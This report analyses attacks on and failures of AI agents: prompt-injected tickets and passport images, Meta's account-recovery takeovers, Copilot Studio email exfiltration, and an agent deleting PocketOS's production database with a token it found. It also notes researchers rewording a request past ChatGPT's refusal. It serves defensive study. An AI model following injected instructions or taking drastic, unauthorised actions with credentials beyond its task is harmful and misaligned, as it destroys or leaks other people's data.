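An attacker who can't read stolen data may still be able to hold it to ransom. Ransomware is normally a malicious program that encrypts a company's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. TrendAI produced a similar effect with a support ticket and Postgres's built-in encryption functions.

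The target agent read new tickets and gave each a priority. A timer started it at regular intervals, and nobody supervised it. TrendAI ran it in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, and connected it to a test database that it could read and change.

The researchers filed a ticket through the public form. After reading the ticket, the agent turned on the database's encryption functions and replaced every customer's email address with an encrypted version. The attacker would know the passphrase, because it came from the ticket. The agent then set the ticket's priority. Its final message mentioned only the priority, because the system prompt prohibited it from explaining database operations.

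In a real business, customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords, and order confirmations would bounce. The company would have to recover the passphrase or restore the addresses from a backup. The attacker might try to delete the ticket that contained the passphrase. A company with a recent, separate backup would be much better off than most ransomware victims whose attackers have encrypted everything.

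The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to find one that worked reliably. They wrote it with help from ChatGPT, which refused at first but cooperated after they reworded the request. They report reproducing the attack with two other agent programs and on a total of six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), but they don't say how many attempts they made on each, so the success rates are unknown. All six models date from 2024 or 2025. TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse this wording but expects another wording to work.

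The agent only needed to read tickets and change their priority, but its account could also change customers' details and add functions to the database.

### The passport that exposed other passports

Banks must check the identity of new customers, and some now use an agent to copy the details from a passport into a database. TrendAI built a test version of such a system. The customer uploaded a picture, and software extracted the text from it. An agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then picked out the name, date of birth and other details, saved them, and showed them to the customer to confirm.

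The researchers added text to a passport image, worded like a note about an incomplete record, with an instruction to fill the issuing authority field with details from recent passports. The text didn't name any tools, but the agent worked out which ones to use. It looked up other customers' passports and wrote their details into the attacker's record. The confirmation page then displayed those details to the attacker.

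An upload filter would have detected only an ordinary image, because the model could read the words only after the bank's own system ran text recognition. The attacker also didn't need a connection to an outside server, because the bank's website delivered the data.

To test how widely the attack worked, the researchers had an AI system write 200 versions of the text and tried each on 13 models (2,600 runs). They counted both full and partial leaks as successes. Park announced that the attack had been "reproduced across 13 frontier models", but TrendAI's fuller account makes the weaker claim that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked something in response to at least one version.

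Park names four vendors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. If there were no others, three successful runs out of 2,600 would be enough to make the weaker claim true. TrendAI charts the outcomes but publishes no success rates, and it says the chart is meant to show breadth, not to rank the models. The results therefore indicate that the weakness isn't confined to one company's models, but a bank can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Even if the success rate is low, an attacker who can upload many passports could eventually succeed, unless the bank notices the failed attempts.

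### What the existing controls stop

According to TrendAI, "The controls most teams already own do not stop return-to-tool". It lists input filters, isolated containers and role-based access control among the controls that fail. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as support worker, and is the usual way to decide which tables an account may use. The controls differ a good deal in what they can do:

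| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Table and column permissions | Reading the table of keys, or changing customers' email addresses | Other people's rows in a table the agent needs, and false content in a field it may change |
| Row-level security | Reading another customer's order or passport | Logins exempt from the policies, and misuse of rows the agent may use |
| Read-only mode in a connector | Copying secrets into a ticket, if the mode works | Leaks through other tools, and flaws in the connector |
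| Network isolation | Outsiders connecting to the database, and data going straight to an attacker's server | Data that the company's own website displays |
| Input filters | Familiar attack phrases | New wordings, and text that becomes readable only after the check |

TrendAI is right about filters, for the reason David C gave. Trend Micro's advice has changed, as Park had recommended "robust input sanitization" after the Pandora tests. TrendAI still recommends a model that screens for attacks, but only as an extra layer to catch common attacks.

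It is also right about isolation. A container can keep an agent away from files and networks it doesn't need, but the agent must still reach its database. In these demonstrations, the company itself showed the attacker the stolen data, in a ticket or on a confirmation page.

The claim about permissions is much weaker. In the demonstration with the read-only connector, the support agent had no reason to open the table of login tokens. TrendAI concedes that denying the agent access to that table would have been the simpler control, and role-based access control exists for this purpose. The same step would have protected the keys in the Supabase demonstration.

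The agent that encrypted the email addresses shouldn't have had permission to change them, although TrendAI maintains that it changed a column "it was legitimately authorized to update". TrendAI recommends dividing the work between two agents and letting the second change only the priority of tickets. Postgres can limit an account to updating a single column. If the original agent had been allowed only to read tickets and change their priority, the database would have blocked the encryption, even without a second agent.

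The passport agent is a better example for TrendAI because it did need the passport table. A table-level permission gives access to every passport in the table, not just the applicant's. As TrendAI says, row-level security would have limited the agent to the applicant's record. But TrendAI lists it among the controls that work, in contrast to those companies already have, even though Postgres has offered it since 2016.

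As built, the test system could not have restricted access through user accounts or row policies, because TrendAI chose SQLite, a small database program that supports neither. A developer would have to switch to another database or put the check in the agent's tool. For instance, the tool could save the current applicant's details but offer no way to look up anyone else's.

To enforce row-level security, the database also needs the identity of the customer whose request the agent is handling. That is simple when a customer has signed in, but an agent on a timer works through tickets from many people with no customer signed in. The program around it would need to open a separate session for each ticket's author and set the customer's identity in a way that the agent can't change. If the policy relied on a setting that any SQL command could alter, an injected instruction could make the agent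 switch to another customer's identity.

All of the leaks, and the encryption, thus depended on permissions that the agent's task did not require. Park correctly warns that an agent can do harm while everything is "within the privileges you gave it", but this is mainly a reason to grant fewer privileges. Monitoring might also have caught the attacks, although TrendAI suggests they would have gone unnoticed. Pomerium remarks that an agent's query to a table of access keys would look suspicious in a log, and TrendAI itself recommends an alert when an agent queries a table outside its task.

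An agent with access only to tickets and their priorities could still follow an attacker's text and move a false complaint to the top of the queue. Some agents also need access to many tables, such as one that answers managers' questions about the whole business. Datadog Security Labs notes a conflict between the open-ended tools that businesses want from agents and the fixed queries that traditional security favours. That conflict did not arise for the ticket agents in these demonstrations, because each needed access to only a few columns.

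## Write access without an attacker: the PocketOS deletion

The database demonstrations all needed an attacker to write something for the agent to read. No attacker was involved when an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database lists the date of the deletion as Friday 24 April 2026.

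Most of the public detail comes from two interested parties. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor, which makes the coding agent, and Railway, which hosted the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, also promotes Railway's own tools for agents. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on what the agent did, but not on the tokens or the backups.

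### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. According to Crane, it hit a credential mismatch (he doesn't specify which login failed) and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage where Railway keeps a database's files.

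To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, which lets programs control the service, and Railway deleted the volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

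The volume held the production database. Railway stored the database's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The latest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

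Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

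Abdelwahab also disputes that the backups were gone, saying the API call only made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, in case a data centre fails. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS.

### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane published the reply as a written confession.

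A language model produces such a reply as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. Its input now included the deletion and a question from the man whose data it had deleted, so an apology with a list of broken rules was a likely continuation, whatever had led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

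Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 documents false reports of this kind. The company reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and found a few in which the model claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. These transcripts came from unfinished versions, so they don't show how often the released model does this.

Other evidence supports parts of the reply. Railway confirms that the agent deleted a production volume, and Crane confirms that nobody had asked it to. A log of the agent's tool calls might show whether it had opened Railway's documentation, but it could not show that the agent "guessed". The reply also quotes a rule that does not strictly cover the deletion. That rule prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command.

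Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, which sells access-control software, nevertheless called the explanation "revealing" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. He concluded that an access control failure, made possible by "unconstrained autonomy", was the cause. That failure is clear from the token and the request, even without the agent's explanation.

### The agent's choice

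The loss happened because the agent chose to delete a volume, the token allowed it, and Railway neither delayed the deletion nor kept the ordinary backups separate.

The agent made two bad choices. It responded to a failed login with the drastic step of deleting storage, and it used a token that Crane had not given it for this task. Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 do something similar before releasing it. An employee had asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched for a token and used one that it knew belonged to someone else. In another case, it shut down all of a user's processes because it thought one of them was broken.

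Anthropic also tested the model on more than 100 coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes or other risky operations. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to grade the transcripts. Greater caution on average doesn't rule out an occasional database deletion.

Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules failed. He argues that such rules are only advisory and the API and token system must enforce the limits. Anthropic's results partly support him. In the coding scenarios, extra instructions telling the model to check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved its safety scores. But when Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks in a graphical interface, it often took unapproved workarounds even though the system prompt discouraged them. Written rules probably make accidents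 less likely, but PocketOS also needed limits that would work even if the model didn't follow the rules.

### What the token allowed

Crane didn't know that a token made for managing domains could delete a production volume. He complains that Railway doesn't let customers limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives full control.

Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. An account token covers everything in a customer's account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it. Railway also supports OAuth, which lets users grant specific permissions to other companies' apps. Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more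 access than it needed.

Crane was therefore wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment. A token restricted to staging should not have been able to delete anything in production. But he probably needed the token for production, because customers use the domains there. The account, workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit what it can do there. By Abdelwahab's description, a project token for production could still have deleted the database, so Crane's complaint about operations holds.

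In the ITPro article, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with the least privilege it needs. That would not have been enough at PocketOS if the agent could still open the file containing Crane's token, because an agent can use the permissions of every credential it can read. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. But even a token that could only change domains might have let the agent take PocketOS's website offline. Keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented both the deletion and that kind of outage.

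Railway now encourages developers to connect agents through its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and the server issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored in files. The server offers only predefined tools, but an agent can still misuse them, so Abdelwahab's claim that this restriction makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The server's limits also wouldn't have applied to PocketOS's agent, which sent its request directly to the API.

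### Why the dashboard waited and the API did not

If Crane had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, he could have cancelled the deletion within 48 hours. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier technical post by Abdelwahab, describes the process. The software checks that the user is an administrator with access to the environment, and asks for a second proof of identity if the customer has set one up. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels in time, it restores the volume; otherwise, it erases the data.

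The API had a command that skipped the wait. Abdelwahab says scripts, such as those that publish new versions of a program, relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. That is reasonable when a developer has decided in advance what the script should delete, but the PocketOS agent decided what to delete while working on something else.

At least one customer had already made the same mistake, with no mention of an agent. On 13 April, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had two conflicting volumes and used the same API command to delete the wrong one, which held the company's production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply didn't mention disaster backups. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap at least eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

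Railway closed this gap within days of Crane's post. It now delays all deletions through the API, and the deletion of backups, by 48 hours. A reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that the API command now has the same grace period as the dashboard.

Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. This would stop a mistaken deletion before it began, but it would also interrupt every script that deletes a volume for a good reason. A delay lets those scripts keep working, but it helps only if someone notices a mistake within two days, as Crane did almost immediately at PocketOS.

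However, the delay only protects whole volumes. An agent with a database login could use SQL to empty the tables immediately, leaving the volume in place. Recovering the data would require a recent backup that the agent's credentials can't delete, and anything recorded since that backup may still be lost. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported another accident, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. The backups restored only part of the data.

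### The same token in an attacker's hands

An attacker with Crane's token would not have needed an agent or a prompt injection, because Railway's API accepted any request with a valid token. The token covered every project in the account, so the attacker could have deleted all the volumes, not just one, and chosen the busiest day to do it. A single request cut PocketOS off from three months of bookings, so the accident gives a rough minimum for the damage an attacker could do. It also suggests a limit to that damage, since at least one recent copy of the data survived.

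The 48-hour delay is weaker protection against an attacker than against an accident. PocketOS knew about the deletion within minutes because its service failed. An attacker could start a deletion on a Friday evening and hope that nobody read the warning email before Sunday evening.

The accident is much weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is. Nobody had written anything to mislead the agent, so the accident is no evidence that a malicious ticket or web page would have produced the same request. Developers train models to resist commands from such sources, but that training didn't apply here because the agent came up with the plan itself. Estimating a failure rate would also require a count of the sessions in which agents found a token and left it alone.

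Six months later, Railway suffered an attack unrelated to PocketOS. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' programs and stole a credential from one of the servers. Railway had intended the credential only for finishing builds, but the internal system that scheduled the builds also accepted it. This gave the attacker access to records of other customers' builds, some of which contained passwords and keys.

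The attacker eventually obtained secrets from up to 1.85 per cent of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the aim was to steal and sell access keys for AI services. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent* reports that the stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. As with Crane's token, a credential worked where its owner hadn't meant it to. But this attacker wanted to copy data rather than destroy it, and neither a deletion delay nor a backup prevents copying. Railway had to cancel every user's sessions and tokens.

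## Account recovery: the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support tool

In spring 2026, attackers took over real Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted support tool. They asked it for a password reset and gave their own email address, and the tool sent the reset link there. Unlike the attacker who broke into Railway, they did not have to steal a credential. Meta has reported the attacks to several US states.

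Meta calls the tool High Touch Support. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, Meta announced in March that it was extending AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account and that the assistant could reset passwords. The product page advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions". The assistant could now use a chat to change the records that determine who controls an account.

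### The missing comparison

Identity is hard to check during account recovery because the person asking can't provide the usual proof, the password. Most services rely instead on a contact detail that the user gave earlier, for example by sending a single-use link to the email address stored with the account. Anyone can request a reset, but they need access to that mailbox to complete it.

With High Touch Support, the person in the chat supplied the address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have rejected the request if this address differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, the system did not compare the two properly and sent the link to the address in the request.

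Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the attack that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the target's home town. In the chat, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The system sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker could use to reset the password.

Entering the code proved only that the person in the chat could open the mailbox they had just named, so an attacker could pass the check with their own mailbox. Location was also weak evidence of identity, because an attacker can often find out where a public figure lives. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), Meta had promoted the assistant in December by saying its systems recognised users' devices and "familiar locations" better than ever.

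Sending links only to the stored address would shut out some honest users, such as someone who opened an account with a work address and has since changed jobs. They need another way to prove the account is theirs. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* suggests notifying a device the service has already verified, as an alternative to sending a confirmation to the original address.

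Facial identity checks have become less reliable. *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), from the security blog The CyberSec Guru, claims that attackers got past an automated identity check by using AI to turn victims' public photos into selfie videos. The Decoder repeats this claim, but Meta's letter doesn't mention such a check, so it is unclear how often attackers faced one.

### Counting the accounts

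*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) first reported Meta's notice to the attorney general of Maine. The notice gave a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Whittaker writes "at least 20,225", but Meta calls its count an upper bound. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that Meta counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and an intruder had probably entered their account. Some of the supposed intruders may have been the owners, using the tool as Meta intended.

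A few days later, Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (The New York Times, 2026) gave a larger number, reporting from internal Meta documents that the attacks affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The breached accounts are presumably the ones in the Maine notice, so the two sources largely agree.

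The attacks affected the remaining 14,000 or so accounts in some lesser way. The attackers may have reset the passwords but failed to get in, though Isaac and Tan don't say so.

It is also unclear where the victims live. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes all 20,225 victims as US users. Meta counted 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, together about 0.3 per cent of the total, but the two states have about 1 per cent of the US population. The total may therefore include people in other countries, unless the attackers targeted unusually few people in those two states.

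Some attackers wanted publicity. They used the Obama White House account, which had posted nothing since 2017, to insult President Trump, and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of a senior Space Force official. Others wanted short usernames. Two of the stolen names had a combined market value of over $1 million, according to The Decoder. The attackers could also have read private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at.

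### Conflicting reports

Engadget reported researchers' claims that the attack worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication, and The Decoder wrote that attackers had bypassed it entirely. Meta says that an attacker who reset a password could log in only if the account's owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

Two-factor authentication very probably did protect the accounts that had it. Meta has an interest in saying so, but Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who posted the video said the same, and they had no reason to play down their method. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the new email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. He apparently counts the emailed code as the second factor, which could explain the confusion about whether the protection worked. Owners with real two-factor authentication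 may still have found that someone had changed their password.

The dates also conflict. Maine's listing dates the start of the attacks to around 17 April, and Meta says it discovered them on 31 May, 44 days later. But 404 Media found Telegram users discussing the flaw as early as March, according to Engadget. The syndicated text of Isaac and Tan's article gives May as the month hackers discovered the flaw, while its photo caption and the extract in GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* give March. May can't be right if the attacks began in April. March is plausible, since Meta was rolling out the assistant then, and hackers may have known about the flaw for weeks before the first takeover that Meta traced.

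Meta dates its emergency fix to 31 May, while The Decoder dates it to the evening of Friday 29 May. Meta's date is more likely, because Krebs on Security found instructions for the attack spreading on Telegram on 31 May. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says attacks reportedly continued after the announcement. Some of those reports could have come from owners who had only just noticed an earlier theft.

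### Whether the AI was at fault

Meta says that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Critics call the case a prompt injection, a confused deputy or both.

In the video that 404 Media describes, the attacker politely asked Meta's assistant for a new email address on the account, as an owner who had lost access to the old one might. The video shows no attempt to override the assistant's rules or disguise an instruction, so a filter for malicious wording would have found nothing to block. The Decoder still considers the attack a prompt injection because a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. A threat researcher at the security company Sophos also called it a form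 of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian. They are right in the broadest sense, since the attackers wrote text and the assistant acted on it.

Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection. He blames Meta for connecting its assistant to a process that let anyone take over an account in one go.

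"Confused deputy" is a better description, because the system used its own authority to reset passwords for people who had no right to the accounts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that malicious requests to agents typically arrive inside a document, email or tool result. The Instagram attackers made their requests directly, like the user who typed the name of the billing file into Hardy's compiler. The reset software also had the information it needed to refuse them, since the correct address was stored with the account.

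Meta's explanation of the cause holds up fairly well. The same bug would have sent the link to the attacker if Meta had used an ordinary web form that asked for a username and an email address. Even a model that was immune to manipulation could have passed on the request, because it looked like any other from a locked-out user. The failure was in authorisation, as when a conventional shop's system shows a customer someone else's order.

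Meta's claim that the tool "worked properly" is harder to accept. It holds only if the address check was not part of the tool, yet in the same letter Meta describes a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system". According to The Decoder, the safeguard was missing from the path that the assistant could call. If Instagram's older reset page compared the addresses and the assistant's path did not, then Meta created the weakness when it connected the assistant. Meta doesn't say in the letter whether the faulty path existed before the assistant, or whether anyone had expected the model to compare the addresses.

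Better testing should have caught the bug in either case, because a tester who entered an address that didn't belong to the account could have seen the link arrive. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes Meta's assurance in March that it was "rigorously testing" its AI support systems.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, expects Meta to have blocked this particular tactic but thinks there are many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". He considers chatbots not trustworthy enough for this work. He is probably right about attempts to persuade a model. According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru described a second method, unpatched at the time, in which attackers supposedly talked Meta's assistant into a "development mode" during Facebook's recovery process. If the report is accurate, this would be a much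 clearer case of prompt injection than the first.

However, Meta can prevent the takeovers without recognising every tactic. If the reset software sends links only to an address already on the account, an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to request a different one. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed this rule and added that the model should never have access to the reset tokens, the secret codes that make the links work. Schneier's objection is strongest when people have lost access to their old mailbox, if Meta lets the model judge whether their other evidence is good enough.

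### Compared with a human support worker

Fraudsters were persuading support staff to reset passwords long before chatbots handled such requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how attackers broke into the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 by impersonating an employee and persuading the company's IT help desk, through a contractor, to reset that person's credentials. The company suspended online orders for clothing and home goods for 46 days and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. The survey recommends a reset procedure that doesn't rely on facts an attacker can research, which would also rule out trusting a caller because of their apparent location.

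Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. The comparison fits attacks that rely on persuasion, but the Instagram attackers needed a username and a rough location rather than a convincing story. They could then reuse the same request on the next account.

This made the attack easy to repeat. If Meta's upper bound is close to the true figure, attackers broke into an average of 460 accounts a day for 44 days. A human help desk would have limited them to the number of calls its staff could answer, and they would have had to convince someone on every call. One worker may also refuse a request that another accepts, so a fraudster has to risk a refusal or keep calling back. The bug in Meta's system could work the same way for everyone who found it. However, correcting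 the code fixes the problem for everyone at once, while a company that retrains its staff can't be sure that all of them will follow the new procedure.

People can also become suspicious, though not reliably, as Marks & Spencer found. A worker might have wondered why the Obama White House account needed a new email address after nine years of inactivity, or mentioned to a colleague that several owners of very short usernames had lost their passwords that morning. Software can look for the same signs. Meta could have set an alert for the number of reset links sent to addresses new to the account. Either it had no such alert or nobody acted on it for six weeks.

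A human can also help after a takeover, but victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach one. That problem is older than the assistant. The *Isgur v. Meta complaint* (2024), which began a class action over earlier account thefts, alleged that Meta did nothing for hacked users after cutting its support staff in 2022 and 2023. Meta says its AI support has improved account recovery, with 30 per cent more users in the United States and Canada recovering hacked accounts last year. If that is accurate, withdrawing the assistant would leave more victims locked out.

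### Meta's remedies and the regulators

In its letter, Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every reset link the tool had sent. It made the owners of potentially affected accounts prove their identity again before logging in, and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to fix how the tool compares email addresses before relaunching it. It is also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

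The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw describe a more limited response, in which Meta staff agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". Both accounts could be true if the attackers got into the tool through that experiment, but Meta's letter to the regulators suggests a broader shutdown.

Meta notified the attorneys general of Maine, Vermont and Nebraska on 5 June and, according to Claim Depot, planned to notify affected users on 19 June. The notices to the states are Meta's own reports, required by state data breach laws, not findings by a regulator that the company broke the law.

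Meta had already warned its investors about attacks on agents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compares AI incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, the SEC. Meta's annual report in January mentioned prompt injection and "other issues related to AI agents". In its quarterly report of 30 April, Meta added AI agents to its list of who might be tricked by outsiders into disclosing information. By then, according to Maine's listing, attackers had been taking over Instagram accounts for almost two weeks.

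## Customer email and tickets: support agents that disclosed other people's data

Meta's support tool sent strangers only one kind of message, a reset link. Many companies let their support agents write whole emails and include anything they find in customer records. An attacker who writes to such an agent may receive those records in the reply.

Anyone can write to a support agent, and its replies can carry data out, so an attacker doesn't need the separate way of moving data that they would need after breaking into a database. The company can't simply block incoming messages or replies, because it has to hear from new customers and answer them.

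The agent's messages also carry the company's name. If a fraudster sends Maya an email posing as Fernhill Lamps, her mail provider may detect that it came from the wrong server. An email from Fernhill's own agent comes from the right server and address, even if an attacker chose the words. Maya may also be waiting for a reply about her lamp, which would give her less reason to suspect the email.

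Zenity, which sells security software for agents, tested these weaknesses by attacking a replica it had built. AppOmni, which sells protection for business software, attacked a real ServiceNow product in its own test set-up. Inti De Ceukelaire attacked the live support systems of companies that run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. None of these researchers describes a theft by criminals.

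### The inbox that answered strangers

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video of a customer service agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without writing code. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how it worked. Customers emailed an inbox to request McKinsey's services. The agent read each email, looked up the customer's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant a summary. Nobody at McKinsey had to start the agent or approve what it sent.

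Sharbat and his colleagues at Zenity built a simpler version that ran whenever an email arrived. They gave it a file matching customers to the staff responsible for them, a tool for fetching records from Salesforce (a widely used customer database) and a tool for sending email. The Salesforce account was a sandbox, a separate copy for testing, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025).

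In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker needed only the address of the inbox. The first emails claimed to correct the agent's instructions and asked what files and tools it had. The agent emailed both lists to the attacker, who could then ask for particular items by name. In response to the next email, the agent sent the whole staff file, about ten rows. In response to another, it sent dozens of Salesforce records, as many as fitted into one reply. This was only part of the company's customer database, although Zenity Labs describes it as the whole. An attacker could have kept asking for more.

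The replica's job was to write to colleagues, but its email tool could send to any address. If the tool had allowed only staff addresses, a consultant might have received an email full of customer records, but the attacker would have received nothing. Zenity Labs recommends listing the exact addresses whose emails may start the agent. This would suit an agent that serves employees, but not a customer service inbox, which has to accept emails from new customers.

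The test reveals a weakness in this design on Microsoft's platform. It doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked anything, because Zenity attacked only the replica, and the promotional video may not have shown every restriction on the real agent.

### Microsoft's fix and the attacks that followed

Zenity Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and released a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. By the time Zenity presented the attack at security conferences in August, the original emails no longer worked.

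Microsoft didn't explain the fix. Zenity Labs inferred from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a filter trained to recognise prompt injections, and warned that attackers could get past it with other wordings. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells protection that runs inside Copilot Studio agents, according to Channel Insider's *Zenity Expands Integration With Microsoft Copilot Studio*. An independent commentary, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), opens by expressing suspicion of security companies' research but treats this case as serious because Microsoft did.

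According to the commentary, a company would also probably not find one malicious email among its agents' activity records. Finding it would be hard if the company had to judge the wording of every message, but easier if it set an alert for any agent that should write only to colleagues and writes to an outside address.

Later findings support the warning about the filter. In December 2025, the security company Tenable reported that a simple prompt injection made its own Copilot Studio test agent leak credit card details (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). A month later, Microsoft disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-21520. An attacker could submit text through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and make a connected agent email them customer data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists Microsoft's assessment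 that the attack required no login and that nobody was known to have used it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, had a similar weakness. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that researchers typed instructions into a public sales enquiry form, and the agent emailed them data about other enquirers. Salesforce patched the flaw but emphasised that customers can have a person approve the agent's actions. According to TechTarget, critics replied that requiring approval undermines the agent's autonomy.

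It is unclear how many companies are exposed. Mitchell writes that over 3,500 public-facing agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks. The figure seems to come from *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its August 2025 talk, which says the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. They counted the agents they could find, whether or not they had shown them to be vulnerable.

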